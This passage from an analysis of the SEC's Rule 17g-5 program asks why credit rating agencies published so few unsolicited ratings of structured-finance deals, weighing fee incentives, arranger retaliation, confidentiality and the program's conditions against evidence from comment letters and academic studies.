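A.M. Best had only eight ratings, which left five firms that could have published unsolicited ratings on any scale, and all five sell ratings to arrangers. Kroll, for example, rated 141 of the 436 asset-backed deals and could have issued unsolicited ratings on the other 295, but it wants the banks behind those deals to hire it next time.

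Moody's, S&P and Fitch earned 91.9% of registered raters' revenue in 2023, while DBRS, Kroll and A.M. Best together earned 6.7%. The three largest firms could therefore most easily afford to issue unpaid ratings, but they also had the most fee income to lose.

### Two raters that changed customers

The program might have suited Realpoint, which sold structured finance ratings to subscribers and had asked the SEC for more access than it got. LACE Financial, another subscriber-paid rater, had not yet entered that market.

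Realpoint and LACE both changed owners in 2010, becoming Morningstar Credit Ratings and Kroll respectively. Both then decided to move toward issuer-paid ratings, sold to arrangers, in the same year that they could first get loan tapes for free. The SEC (2026) recalled their decisions in an order about another firm.

This is fairly strong evidence about where the money was, but weaker evidence about the program, because the new owners may have had their own plans and nobody knew yet how well the websites would work.

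### Egan-Jones, which investors mostly pay

Egan-Jones (2026) says it works mostly for investors, not for companies seeking ratings on their own debt. The SEC approved it for asset-backed securities in December 2008, so it could use the program from the first day. Yet there is no record of it issuing an unsolicited structured rating under the program. It may have issued the two ratings that trade groups reported in 2011, or shown some ratings only to subscribers.

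That opportunity narrowed in January 2013, when the SEC revoked Egan-Jones's registration for the class. The firm could reapply after 18 months but did not do so until October 2025. The SEC (2026) opened a formal review the following March. It questioned when the firm had begun issuing structured finance ratings, whether its customers' certificates were valid, and whether it had the money and management to produce ratings with integrity.

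Any rater that wants to add this class needs certificates from at least two large institutional investors stating that they have used its ratings in the class for the past three years. The rater therefore has to find buyers for its structured finance ratings before it has official status in that market.

The SEC refused Egan-Jones's application on 12 August 2026. Corso (2026) reported in the legal news service Law360 that the SEC had ruled that the application contained inaccurate information about the firm's asset-backed business. Egan-Jones (2026) replied that it had applied at the request of clients and expected to resolve any concerns. In October the firm announced that it had hired a former branch chief from the SEC's credit ratings office (Jarvis, 2026, *Egan-Jones Taps Ex-SEC Examiner To Oversee Ratings*).

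Even with the registration, Egan-Jones might not have become a public critic of other raters. Apart from its subscription service, it mostly rates private placements, securities that a borrower sells directly to a few investors. The SEC says clients request these ratings and are typically the only ones who receive the reports. Egan-Jones also markets the service to institutions "seeking to raise capital", which have the same interest in a high rating as any other seller.

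Investors can want high ratings too. Insurers commonly use ratings to work out how much capital they must hold against an investment, and a better rating usually means less capital. Having investors pay for ratings removes the arranger's influence, but an insurer that already owns a bond may not want a strict opinion of it.

Egan-Jones covers some structured products without the registration. In August 2026, it published an analysis of 1,622 collateralized loan obligations (CLOs), which are pools of corporate loans cut into tranches (Egan-Jones, 2026). Egan-Jones did not state in the analysis who requested or paid for its CLO ratings, so they may not be unsolicited. The firm said it viewed these deals more positively than other raters did, whereas the SEC had hoped outsiders would catch ratings that were too high. Egan-Jones reported 20 analysts in early 2024, which would mean about 81 CLOs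 each if they did nothing else, so its analysis of each deal is probably much lighter than a hired rater's.

### What a rating has to earn

A non-hired rater with free access still has to decide whether a rating is worth publishing. In simple terms, it should publish only if:

revenue + reputation > analysis + surveillance + expected lost fees

Revenue is whatever anyone pays for the rating. Reputation is the future business the rater expects to win by being right. Analysis includes getting the data and paying people to study it. Surveillance is the cost of keeping the rating up to date until the deal is paid off. Expected lost fees are the fees arrangers might take away, multiplied by the chance that they do.

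In the $400 million car-loan example, the bank hired Rater A, and Rater B is the outsider. All the numbers are invented. Suppose the bank also pays Rater B $500,000 a year to rate its credit-card deals, and there is a 20% chance that the bank would move a year of that business elsewhere if Rater B published a low rating. Rater B's expected loss is then $100,000. If a correct public warning would bring Rater B $1 million in new business, and Rater B sees a 5% chance that the deal goes badly enough to prove it right, the reputation term is $50,000.

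| Invented figures, with free data | Rater B | Same rater with no arranger clients |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from subscribers | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Reputation | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Analysis | −$60,000 | −$60,000 |
| Surveillance for four years | −$40,000 | −$40,000 |
| Expected lost fees | −$100,000 | nothing |
| **Result** | **−$130,000** | **−$30,000** |

Before June 2010, an outsider generally could not get the tape for a new deal at any price, so the analysis term was in effect infinite. The program cut it to $60,000, the cost of the analysts' time, but Rater B is still $130,000 short. Free data is enough only when the benefits exceed all the other costs.

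The result can change if a deal looks bad enough. If Rater B thinks the deal has a one-in-four chance of failing, the reputation term rises to $250,000, and the rating becomes worth publishing despite the lost fees. Such a reward is plausible, since Egan-Jones still advertises its early warnings about Enron, WorldCom and Lehman Brothers, which failed between 2001 and 2008.

### No fee at the start, and none later

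The simplest explanation is that nobody pays for an unsolicited rating. A hired agency receives a fee for the initial rating and often further fees for monitoring it, which is known as surveillance. S&P's parent company named surveillance as a key source of growth in 2023. An agency that hasn't been hired must do both the rating and the monitoring at its own expense.

DBRS had the skill and free data to rate commercial mortgage deals without being hired, but it apparently did not do so. It rated nine of the 25 conduit deals in 2022 and none of the 26 in 2023. It still had the expertise, since it rated 13 deals backed by a single borrower's property in 2023. Some of its analysts probably also had time to spare, because its parent reported that revenue in the division that includes DBRS fell 9.1% to $215.4 million, mainly because of weak demand for commercial mortgage ratings. Yet the trade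 groups for this market know of no unsolicited rating since 2010.

The expense alone probably did not stop DBRS. If each rating had cost $100,000, a figure assumed here for illustration, ten unsolicited ratings would have cost less than half a percent of the division's revenue. Firms spend more than that on marketing when they expect a return, so a better explanation is that DBRS expected no return.

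But a fear of offending arrangers could also explain the same case. DBRS presumably wanted to work on conduit deals again, and an arranger did hire it for one in the first half of 2024.

### Readers who benefit without paying

Investors might not pay for an outside rating even if it is worth more to them than it costs. Suppose 50 investors are considering the car-loan deal, and a good second opinion would save each of them $5,000 in expected losses. Their combined gain of $250,000 would cover all of Rater B's costs. But once the rating is public, each investor can read it for free and leave the others to pay, which economists call free-riding.

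A rating agency can use subscriptions to keep out readers who do not pay, but an arranger has less to fear from a low rating that only a few clients can see.

Investors do pay for ratings when they can keep the benefit for themselves. SEC staff describe a growing market in private ratings, which raters give only to the issuer or to selected investors. Insurers are prominent users because their regulators accept these ratings when setting capital requirements. According to the association of state insurance regulators, small and medium-sized raters issue over 80% of the private ratings on insurers' investments. Investors can therefore support a ratings business, though here they are paying for a regulatory benefit rather than a public warning.

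Free-riding doesn't explain why large investors did not order ratings themselves. A fund buying $100 million of the senior tranche could get another rating for $100,000, or 0.1% of its stake, and it would not matter much if others read the result. Yet the commercial mortgage trade groups had heard of no such request, at least for existing deals. Either large investors had another way to check the deals or they did not value another rating very much.

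### Ratings that nobody needs

Some investors use ratings mainly to satisfy a rule. Suppose a pension fund's guidelines require a AAA rating from both Moody's and S&P. An unsolicited AA from Kroll would not bar the fund from buying the security, and an unsolicited AAA would not help the security meet the requirement. A bond index that counts only certain raters has the same effect on the funds that track it.

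The main evidence for this explanation is that subprime investors tended to consider only the three largest raters. But the list of acceptable raters can change. Kroll began rating structured products only after 2010, and by 2023 it was rating every conduit deal. Guidelines also do little to explain why Moody's and S&P did not issue unsolicited ratings. If a fund's guidelines name Moody's, an unsolicited AA from Moody's could stop the fund from buying.

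Investors who already own the security may not welcome a lower rating, because it could force them to sell it or hold more capital. Investors who have not bought yet have the clearest interest in a frank opinion, but they have little time before the sale.

Investors may also do their own analysis. A Bloomberg News column responding to the Journal's article argued that the biggest investment firms have strong in-house analysts who know that raters lean toward high grades and adjust for it. The column added that just about any professional buyer of corporate bonds would say they don't rely on published ratings, because market prices move first.

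That argument is less convincing for structured products, because a new trust has no accounts or share price. Investors also cannot use the program's websites, so a fund that wanted an independent study of the data posted there would have had good reason to commission a registered rating agency.

They may have felt that they had enough ratings. The entries for conduit deals in the table above add up to 78 ratings on 26 deals, or three per deal, and a fourth might have seemed to add little. But the arranger picked and paid for all three, and the two active raters it left out may have been the strictest.

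### Angry clients and rivals

An arranger that dislikes an unsolicited rating can stop hiring the rater that published it. The SEC has long recognized this kind of pressure. Another part of Rule 17g-5 generally prohibits a rater from issuing ratings requested by a client that supplied 10% or more of the rater's revenue in the previous year, because the SEC thought the rater would find it difficult to remain impartial if such a client could withdraw its business. (This limit is separate from the ten-percent condition in the certification.)

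Kroll and Morningstar, two newcomers that might have challenged the established raters, both needed exemptions from this limit. The SEC exempted Kroll in 2011 and Morningstar in 2012, and extended each exemption twice, most recently in late 2015. Both firms had started with commercial mortgages, where a small number of arrangers accounted for much of their revenue during the program's first years.

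Raters have nevertheless published commentary on each other's ratings, and the Bloomberg column praises Kroll for speaking publicly without issuing a rating. If fear of arrangers were the main reason raters didn't issue unsolicited ratings, they would probably have avoided critical commentary too. Commentary brings some of the publicity of an unsolicited rating without the expense of years of surveillance, which suggests that cost also deterred them. But commentary can be vaguer than a rating, and an arranger may mind a general complaint about the market less than an AA rating on its own senior tranche.

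Rivals can retaliate too. Moody's and S&P each rated half of the conduit deals in 2023. If Moody's published a low rating on a deal that only S&P had rated, S&P could do the same to Moody's next client. Both would then have angry clients, and neither would necessarily have gained business. With only five active raters, each could foresee this and hold back without any agreement. This is an inference from the market's structure, and there is no direct evidence that raters reasoned this way.

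### Legal exposure

A published rating also carries legal risks. Investors who lose money may sue a rater that was too generous, and an arranger whose deal became harder to sell may threaten to sue one that was too harsh. A hired rater faces similar risks, but its fee helps pay for lawyers and insurance. An unsolicited rater may also have received no answers from the arranger about gaps in the data, which could make its rating harder to defend.

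Issuing ratings also brings regulatory duties. Since the SEC's 2014 amendments, a rater has had to publish a form with each rating action. The form describes the method, the data and how sensitive the rating is to its assumptions, and it comes with a statement that no other business activity influenced the rating. SEC examiners check these forms, and in 2024 they criticized one rater because some of its forms gave the wrong rating or misnamed the rated entity. A rater that publishes only commentary does not have to produce the form.

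But the five active raters already carry these risks and duties on thousands of ratings. One more rating adds some exposure, which seems unlikely to stop a rater with a good reason to publish.

### Which explanations predict no ratings at all?

Most of these explanations predict few unsolicited ratings rather than none, because deals differ. If the problem is unpaid analysis, surveillance or legal risk, a rater should still publish when a deal looks bad enough to make a warning worthwhile. If the problem is free-riding, there should be few public ratings but more private ones. If raters fear losing business, those without arranger clients should still publish, and those with such clients should rate deals from arrangers that never hire them.

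Investors' guidelines would account for a complete absence of unsolicited ratings, but only from raters that the guidelines do not name. Mutual restraint among the five active raters would also account for it, but only until one of them issued an unsolicited rating.

The lack of a paying customer is the best-supported explanation for why outsiders issued so few ratings. If publishing had been worthwhile in just one in a thousand of the 5,920 yearly openings, they would have issued about six ratings a year, or roughly 90 over fifteen years, but the highest known count is two. That gap is hard to explain unless an unsolicited rating earned close to nothing on almost every deal. Fear of arrangers probably made the shortfall larger for the five active raters.

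Fear of losing arrangers' business cannot explain why Egan-Jones and A.M. Best also published few or no unsolicited ratings, since they had much less of that business to lose. But judging by recent figures of 20 analysts at Egan-Jones and eight structured finance ratings at A.M. Best, they also had little capacity for the work. Realpoint came closest to having both expertise and independence, until its new owner moved it toward selling ratings to arrangers.

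## Did the rule's own conditions discourage its use?

The program's conditions probably deprived investors of some useful criticism and perhaps a few ratings, but none of them explains why outsiders published almost no ratings.

Many of the complaints about the rule's drafting date from 2013, when the SEC was considering having a board, rather than the arranger, choose the first rater for each structured deal. Trade groups opposed that system and proposed improving Rule 17g-5 instead, so they had a reason to describe the problems with the rule's data-access program as fixable. SEC staff had already found that raters rarely used the program to produce unsolicited ratings, according to a letter from the law firm Locke Lord (2013).

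The SEC held a public roundtable on 14 May 2013 and devoted one of its three panels to the program. The *Credit Ratings Roundtable Agenda* (2013) listed questions about what would happen without the ten-percent condition, whether issuers were obstructing access, and whether investors should see the data. The eight panelists included two raters (Fitch and Morningstar), an issuer, an investor and an economist. According to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Securitization Players Endorse Unsolicited Rating Requirement, Differ on Specifics* (2013), participants largely praised the rule but disagreed about how to change it. Kevin Duignan of Fitch said that raters were now "all getting the same information".

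### The price of browsing

The SEC wrote the ten-percent condition to keep out raters that only wanted to study other firms' deals. Moody's Investors Service (2013) told the SEC that the condition could also discourage raters from looking for deals to criticize. An outsider that agrees with the hired rater has little reason to publish, because investors learn nothing new from its opinion. It has to open the files on many deals to find the few on which it disagrees, and it must then rate a tenth of all the deals whose files it opened.

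Suppose Rater B disagrees with the hired rater on one deal in fifty. If it opens 200 deals, it will find about four that deserve a warning, but the rule requires it to rate 20. The other 16 ratings would repeat the hired raters' conclusions, which investors already know. If each rating costs $100,000 to produce and keep up to date, Rater B would spend $1.6 million on those 16.

The Structured Finance Industry Group (2013), the American Securitization Forum (2013) and SIFMA (2013), a trade association for securities firms, banks and asset managers, also wanted the condition changed:

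| Who wrote | What they proposed |
|---|---|
| Moody's Investors Service | Remove the condition |
| Structured Finance Industry Group | Remove it and allow unlimited access |
| SIFMA | Lower or remove the threshold |
| American Securitization Forum | Let raters open many more deals before it applies, and count commentary published by closing toward the 10% |
| Locke Lord | Replace it with a fixed number of unsolicited ratings per rater per year |

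Locke Lord's quota would certainly produce ratings, but a rater could fill it with deals on which it agreed with everyone else.

If the condition had been the main obstacle, raters would still have examined the nine deals a year that they could open without having to rate any. Five raters would have examined 675 deals this way over fifteen years. If they had disagreed with the existing rating on one deal in fifty, they would have found about 13 that warranted a warning, compared with the highest known count of two unsolicited ratings. They would have found more if they had chosen the weakest-looking deals.

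This test assumes that raters count deals. If every tranche counts separately, nine securities may amount to a single deal. The same calculation then gives only one or two disagreements in fifteen years, which is close to the actual record. But the 2013 letters mostly describe the condition in terms of transactions, issuances or websites, so raters probably read it as counting deals, which is the more generous reading.

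Locke Lord also claimed that the SEC had waived the condition so often that many firms believed it no longer applied to them. If so, those firms could open as many files as they liked and still published almost nothing. The claim also suggests that raters were opening more files by 2013 than the trade groups had found in 2011, because a rater that opens only a few has little need for a waiver. Locke Lord did not say how many waivers the SEC granted or to whom, so this is weaker evidence than the unused free examinations.

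### People without a password

The SEC kept investors, academics and unregistered analysts off the websites because it could not check what they did with confidential data. Some of them might have had reasons to publish that the rating agencies did not have.

BlackRock (2013), which then managed $3.9 trillion, asked the SEC to make issuers disclose the underlying loan data to investors, possibly through the same websites. Investors could then check the data behind a rating and do their own analysis. Moody's Investors Service wanted all market participants to receive at least as much as the websites contained. SIFMA could not give a single answer because its investor members strongly supported access while its issuer members had concerns, pointing out that some of the files were confidential and others were preliminary.

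Fitch Ratings (2011) had suggested the smaller step of publishing the raters' lists of deals without the loan data. Investors could then see which raters had reviewed a deal but not rated it, and ask why. The American Securitization Forum wanted issuers to disclose much the same information in their offering documents. Moody's objected to a related idea, disclosing preliminary ratings, because it expected arrangers to respond by not approaching raters whose published methods were strict. That objection applies here too, because there would then be no dropout to disclose.

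The exclusion could have been the main obstacle only if the people it kept out wanted to publish. BlackRock's letter doesn't suggest that investors did. It describes credit analysis as part of an asset manager's own investment decisions. A fund that finds an overrated security can choose not to buy it and gains little by telling its competitors.

Academics do publish, but a paper that takes a year to write comes too late to warn the buyers of a deal that sells this month. Academics could have studied whether a rater had been too generous across hundreds of deals, and the loss of such studies may be the exclusion's greatest harm. An unregistered research firm could have worked faster but would have had as much trouble as a registered rater finding someone to pay. Wider access might therefore have produced more analysis, but probably few timely public warnings and no registered ratings.

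### Evidence that a critic cannot show

A rater that uses an arranger's website promises to keep the contents confidential. This protects borrowers' details and the arranger's business information, but it makes ratings hard to explain. Suppose Rater B rates the senior tranche of the car-loan deal AA because a tenth of the loans have no recorded income. Investors will ask why Rater A rated it AAA, but Rater B has promised not to reveal the file on which its answer is based.

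Moody's Investors Service listed confidentiality first among three features of the rule that made unsolicited ratings difficult. SEC rules already required a rater to publish, with each structured rating, a comparison of the deal's legal protections for investors with those in similar deals. The Dodd-Frank Act was about to add a description of the data behind the rating. Moody's warned that a rater the arranger had not hired might violate its certification and the website's terms by publishing this information. A hired rater has a contract with the arranger and can get permission to disclose more.

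The Structured Finance Industry Group reported that several panelists at the roundtable also said the confidentiality agreements caused problems for some raters. The group proposed that outside raters face terms no stricter than those for hired raters. It still wanted issuers and others involved in the offering to control the first release of a deal's terms, which would have prevented a critic from publishing before they announced the deal. Locke Lord asked the SEC to study the agreements and issue guidance.

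If confidentiality discouraged critics from publishing, unsolicited commentary should appear mainly on deals whose details were already public. Securities registered with the SEC have a public prospectus that a critic can quote, while those sold under Rule 144A, an exemption for sales to large institutions, generally do not. Moody's said it had published unsolicited commentary only when the offering document was public or the hired rater's press release disclosed enough. That fits the prediction, and it is the best-documented effect of any of the program's conditions.

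If confidentiality had been the main reason for the lack of ratings, outsiders should have rated registered deals, whose prospectuses are public. Moody's considered the information in an offering document generally adequate for its commentary, yet it later said it had issued no unsolicited rating under the rule on any kind of deal. This evidence is not conclusive, because a full rating might have required Moody's to cite more than the prospectus contained.

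Moody's experience also casts some doubt on Fitch Ratings' claim that the program encouraged the major raters to publish commentary on mortgage, asset-backed and other deals. If the other raters worked as Moody's did, they could have written much of that commentary without the program. The certification allows raters to use the websites only to determine or monitor ratings, which does not clearly cover commentary.

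Moody's and both securitization groups wanted the SEC to encourage commentary as well as ratings. The Structured Finance Industry Group reasoned that commentary costs less than a full rating, so more raters would take part. This is plausible, but the SEC had set out to produce ratings.

### Too little time before the sale

The rule sets no minimum period between the first posting and the sale. An outside rater gets the files at the same time as the hired rater, but it may know much less about the lender. The Structured Finance Industry Group similarly said that raters chosen by a board would need time to learn about the arranger, its industry and its loans. It also warned that a delay could make arrangers miss good market conditions and lose a lot of money, which is also an argument against a compulsory waiting period.

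Egan-Jones and Realpoint had asked for more time in 2008, but the 2013 letters from Moody's, BlackRock, Locke Lord and the three trade groups did not ask for a waiting period. The Structured Finance Industry Group proposed letting raters prepare by studying and modeling one of an arranger's deals so that they could respond quickly to the next. This is risky under the existing rule because a rater that opens a file only to practise is not determining or monitoring a rating, and the file still counts toward the ten.

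If lack of time had been the main obstacle, outside agencies would have published ratings after the sale. A rating published two months later is too late for the first buyers, but it can still warn later ones and embarrass the hired agency. Outside agencies would also have got to know lenders that sell similar deals several times a year, and rated their deals first. There is no sign of either pattern, so the short deadline at most helps to explain the lack of ratings before the sale.

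### No right to an answer

The SEC had declined to make arrangers answer outsiders' questions, which spared them from dealing with firms they had not chosen to work with.

The complaints hardly mention this, though it seems like a serious handicap for an outsider. The roundtable's agenda included impediments from issuers and any "other obstacles". Locke Lord mentioned the difficulty of finding websites and passwords, and Moody's gave its three objections. Neither asked for meetings or a right to replies, nor did BlackRock or the trade groups. The trade groups' silence means little, since their members included issuers who would have had to answer the questions. Moody's silence is more informative, because it was explaining why it found unsolicited ratings difficult.

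If unanswered questions had been the main obstacle, outside raters would probably have rated simple deals, such as a pool of car loans from a familiar lender, and avoided complicated ones, such as a mortgage on an unusual building. They could also have shown the SEC a record of arrangers refusing their requests for explanations. Having no right to answers may have made raters less confident in their opinions, but that is an inference.

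### Raters that had already said no

The combined effect of these conditions may have been decisive even if no single condition was. Deals that an arranger shows to three raters before hiring two allow a test of this. The third rater has already formed a view of the deal and done part of the analysis, so it doesn't have to search 200 deals for a disagreement. It has probably also had a chance to ask questions.

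Fitch Ratings found numerous prospectuses from the program's first year or so that described which raters had seen a deal and which the arranger had selected. One, which Fitch called typical, disclosed that Fitch would have required a significantly larger cushion for a AAA rating and warned investors that any rating Fitch chose to publish might be significantly lower than the hired rater's. Confidentiality was less of a problem because the offering document already disclosed the disagreement.

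Dayen (2013), in *SEC Convenes Foot-Dragging Roundtable on Rating Agency Reform*, quotes a Bloomberg report from around the time of the roundtable on two similar cases. In a deal linked to a Manhattan skyscraper, Fitch said investors needed more protection and did not rate the securities, while Moody's and Kroll gave them top grades. S&P and DBRS gave top-tier ratings to $629 million of Exeter Finance bonds backed by loans to car buyers with bad credit, although Moody's and Fitch said they would not.

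Fitch and Moody's had found deals to criticize and were willing to disagree in public, yet both later said they had never issued an unsolicited rating under the rule. They may have felt they had already made their point, and that a formal rating would add little and require years of surveillance. Confidentiality could still have limited what they said about the loans, but the other conditions are unlikely to have mattered much in these cases.

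Even the American Securitization Forum, which argued that a revised rule would work, conceded that liability and the lack of payment might limit its use. It proposed calling the results "credit opinions" to reduce liability but did not propose a way to pay for them.

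## What else did the access achieve, and what did it cost?

Before the program, an arranger that hired two raters could send one of them more than it sent the other, and neither could easily find out. The program made this much harder to do with written information, because both raters can check the arranger's website. Each can also read the written answers to the other's questions. Kevin Duignan, who ran structured finance at Fitch, said in 2013 that the rule had eliminated "information arbitrage" among raters, as Inside Mortgage Finance reported.

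This benefit does not depend on anyone publishing an unsolicited rating, and it may be the program's most useful result. But the evidence for it is a remark by an executive whose firm supported the rule. Nobody appears to have tested whether hired raters became more accurate as a result.

Outside raters gained less from the access than hired raters did. In National Mortgage News' *Unsolicited Ratings Encouraged More in Theory than in Practice*, Becky Cao of Morningstar pointed out that the files contain sellers' answers to other raters' questions. If an outside rater's model requires the borrowers' employment histories and the hired rater's does not, the arranger may never have posted them.

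Morningstar used the files, mainly for a surveillance service that investors paid to read. Some of the data therefore reached investors in summarized form, even though Morningstar's Brian Grow described full unsolicited ratings as scarce. This counts against the 2025 claim by the commercial property trade groups that non-hired raters do not use the data, at least for earlier years. It is unclear whether DBRS continued the practice after the two firms merged.

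### Criticism without a rating

Since the program's first year, raters have publicly criticized deals they did not rate. By June 2011 Fitch had published two such comments on new deals, according to Asset Securitization Report's *Fitch Restates Policy on Unsolicited Ratings Commentary*. One was on an American Home Mortgage deal and the other on DECO 2011-CSPK, a British commercial mortgage deal that the rule did not cover. Fitch said it would comment only if investors were very interested and its view differed materially from the hired raters'. It considered a comment "often more effective" than an unsolicited rating.

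A 2012 case shows how little a comment might change. Credit Suisse hired Fitch to rate securities backed by high-quality home loans and paid the full fee upfront, according to an unnamed source in Asset Securitization Report's *Credit Suisse Drops Fitch from RMBS Deal*. Fitch concluded that the cushion against losses was too small for a AAA rating, so the bank dropped Fitch. S&P and DBRS gave AAA ratings to about $683 million of the securities.

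Fitch published its objections after the bank had set the price. The source said that they had no material effect on pricing, as the timing would suggest. But investors reportedly knew of the objections beforehand and still showed good interest in the deal, which is stronger evidence that they had little influence. Fitch also did not need the program to find the problem, because it had started work on the deal as a hired rater.

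In 2013 Fitch commented on NRP Mortgage Trust 2013-1, a pool of large home loans made by First Republic Bank. It praised the loans but noted that nearly 75% of them were in California, so a regional slump could affect most of the pool. Fitch would have required a loss cushion of 9% to 10% for a AAA rating, and the deal had 7.6% (National Mortgage News' *Fitch Wanted More AAA Credit Enhancement on Jumbo Deal*). Kroll had given several of the tranches preliminary AAA ratings. It is unclear whether Fitch had opened the program's files.

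Fitch also objected to early deals backed by rented houses because of their low "debt yield", the cash a property produces each year divided by the debt on it. Three recent deals had debt yields below 5%, compared with roughly 9% for typical apartment-building deals from Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored mortgage company. Fitch feared that the owners would be unable to refinance when their loans came due, so it capped its ratings for such deals at single-A. Other raters gave some of them AAA because they counted on the houses being foreclosed on and sold.

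The practice continued until at least May 2019, when Fitch criticized other raters for accepting too little protection against losses on deals backed by loans from online marketplace lenders (Ivey, 2019, *Fitch Critical of Ratings on Marketplace Lending ABS*).

These comments gave investors a second opinion, but the program's data probably contributed little to them. Grow said raters had based their unsolicited commentary on public data, and Moody's had told the SEC the same about its own commentary. In 2020 the head of the SEC's credit ratings office was still asking whether raters should be able to use the websites for commentary (Kane, 2020, *The SEC's Office of Credit Ratings and NRSRO Regulation*). The rule may still have encouraged critics indirectly, since Fitch described its comments as "in the spirit of the rule".

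The critics competed with the firms they criticized. Mark Adelson, a longtime bond market researcher, told National Mortgage News that before the crisis a rater could dismiss a rival's unsolicited rating as "sour grapes". The wave of downgrades after 2007 made investors less willing to accept that answer.

Investors could also draw conclusions from a rater's absence. They demanded higher yields on commercial mortgage deals without a Fitch or Moody's rating, yet arrangers left Fitch off 18 of 33 deals through July 2015 (GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies approach a crossroad in CMBS*). The higher yields penalized arrangers that avoided the two firms, without either firm having to publish anything, but many arrangers must have thought the penalty worth paying.

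### Did the threat of an outside rating restrain hired raters?

The SEC had hoped that the mere prospect of outside ratings would help hired raters resist pressure from arrangers. Economists do not appear to have measured this effect separately, and doing so would be hard.

The simplest test, comparing structured finance ratings before and after June 2010, cannot isolate the rule's effect because other events could also have changed ratings. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act a month later, new raters were entering the market, and the established ones had just been through a humiliating failure.

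Corporate bonds are a rough comparison because the program never covered them. In most of his tests, deHaan (2016), in *Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings*, found that corporate ratings improved after the crisis. He considered this consistent with raters responding to public criticism and pressure from regulators. An improvement in structured ratings over the same years would therefore not by itself show that the program worked.

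Two studies of structured products looked for "catering", in which a rater relaxes its standards to match a competitor or please an arranger. One of them, Owlett's 2016 undergraduate thesis *A Re-Examination of Rating Shopping and Catering using Post-Crisis Data on CDOs*, examined 622 AAA tranches of CDOs issued from 2009 to 2013. If raters cater, a second AAA rating gives investors little information, because the second firm may have just matched the first. A second AAA is a good sign if arrangers only shop for ratings, since a single AAA may then mean that another firm refused to give one.

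Owlett found that tranches rated only by S&P were 1.8 times as likely to be downgraded as those rated by both S&P and Moody's, and tranches rated only by Moody's were 3.9 times as likely. Before the crisis, tranches with both ratings had done worse. He concluded that catering had largely disappeared but shopping had not. This would be consistent with the rule having deterred catering, but Owlett did not compare deals from before and after June 2010, and he had no comparison group of deals not covered by the rule.

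Karimov, Kara and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Regulatory Changes on Rating Shopping and Rating Catering Behavior*, found a similar pattern in the yields investors demanded on 12,469 European tranches issued between 1998 and 2018. After Europe's post-crisis reforms, investors no longer treated full agreement among raters as a warning sign, but they still seemed to suspect rating shopping when a tranche had few published ratings. Yields reflect what investors believed, which could differ from what raters did. Karimov and colleagues could not separate the effect of the reforms from that of the crisis.

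Many European deals are exempt from the program. If signs of catering faded there too, something other than the program was probably responsible, such as Europe's own rules or the 2008 financial crisis.

### A rater that needed business

*Reputation and Competition in the Credit Ratings Market* (Baghai and Becker, 2016) provides the most detailed evidence on whether inflated ratings persisted. It examines "fusion" deals, which combine a few large commercial mortgages with many smaller ones. In July 2011, after questions from investors, S&P found that it had been using inconsistent calculations for these deals. It withdrew its preliminary ratings on a nearly complete $1.5 billion Goldman Sachs deal, and arrangers stopped hiring it for fusion deals for more than a year. In September 2012 S&P published new criteria, which some market participants called lenient, and it won a new fusion deal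 within weeks.

Baghai and Becker collected 3,678 ratings on the tranches of 153 fusion deals from 2008 to 2014. They converted the letters to numbers, with AAA as 1 and A+ as 5, so a lower number means a better rating. They then compared S&P with Moody's and Fitch on the same tranches:

effect = (S&P − others, after July 2011) − (S&P − others, before July 2011)

Comparing ratings of the same tranche removes differences in loan quality. Before July 2011, S&P never disagreed with the other two agencies on any tranche in the sample, so the second bracket is zero. Afterwards, its ratings were about a tenth of a notch higher on average. A notch is one step on the scale, such as from A to A+, so this average could mean that S&P rated one tranche in ten a notch higher and matched the others on the rest.

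The gap grew to between a fifth and a quarter of a notch when Baghai and Becker excluded tranches that every rater had graded AAA. It appeared in larger deals and in deals from issuers with a large market share, which were worth the most to S&P. They found no gap in other types of commercial mortgage deals, where S&P had kept its clients.

These results are evidence that the program did not strongly deter inflated ratings. It had been in force for more than two years when S&P returned to the market. S&P published its higher ratings on tranches where investors could already see a lower rating from Moody's or Fitch. An unsolicited rating would have given investors much the same information, so the remote possibility of one was unlikely to deter S&P from rating higher. The results cannot show how ratings changed when the program began, because the three raters had no fusion deals to rate between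 mid-2008 and mid-2010.

The gap was small, however, and the threat of outside ratings may have helped limit it. S&P's concern for its reputation and the SEC's yearly examinations could have had the same effect. Baghai and Becker compared S&P only with its rivals, so they could not detect leniency that all three agencies shared.

*Competition and Credit Ratings After the Fall* (Flynn and Ghent, 2018) found that firms entering structured finance after the crisis gave higher ratings than the established ones, particularly on interest-only tranches. It also found suggestive evidence that the established firms became more generous as the newcomers gained business. Around 2014, some of the largest buyers of commercial mortgage securities complained to the SEC that riskier deals were getting higher ratings, according to National Mortgage News' *Ratings shopping never died in CMBS market now facing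 crisis*.

Morningstar, itself a newcomer, took a more favorable view. It said that rating shopping was "alive and well" but that raters had not lowered their standards so far (Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Rule Ineffective Against Rating Shopping, CRAs Standing Firm on Rating Methodologies*).

Outsiders who opened the files might have found many problems to report. A study of $650 billion of commercial mortgages by John Griffin and Alex Priest found that nearly a third significantly overstated expected earnings compared with the properties' past results (McCombs School of Business' *Underwriting Fraud Imperils Commercial Mortgage Bonds*). The CRE Finance Council, or CREFC, objected that the study did not account for differences between types of property. It added that raters and investors do their own analysis, and if they corrected the figures, overstated earnings need not have inflated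 ratings.

Direct penalties probably gave raters more reason to be careful than the threat of an outside rating did. In 2015 the SEC barred S&P from rating fusion deals for a year, and S&P paid about $58 million to settle the SEC's charges. In 2020 Kroll paid $2 million after the SEC found that its analysts could adjust their assumptions about a building's revenue without following a set method or recording a reason. Kroll neither admitted nor denied the finding. An outside rater could not have seen those adjustments on an arranger's website, which holds only what the arranger sent to the hired rater.

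### Half an hour a month

The SEC estimated in 2024 that the program takes 61,899 hours and costs about $14.1 million a year:

| Task | How the SEC reached the hours | Hours a year | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired raters list new deals | 1,480 deals × 2 raters × 1 hour | 2,960 | $885,040 |
| Arrangers post the initial data | 1,480 deals × 1 hour | 1,480 | $312,280 |
| Arrangers post surveillance data | 9,250 deals × 30 minutes × 12 months | 55,500 | $11,710,500 |
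| Arrangers post due diligence forms | 1,480 forms × 10 minutes | 247 | $91,884 |
| Raters complete certifications | 6 raters × 2 hours | 12 | $4,464 |
| Raters and arrangers document foreign exemptions | 425 deals × 2 raters × 2 hours | 1,700 | $1,122,000 |
| **Total** | | **61,899** | **$14,126,168** |

The cost of the last task includes $374,000 for arrangers' lawyers, but the SEC left the lawyers' 850 hours out of the total, which would otherwise be 62,749 hours.

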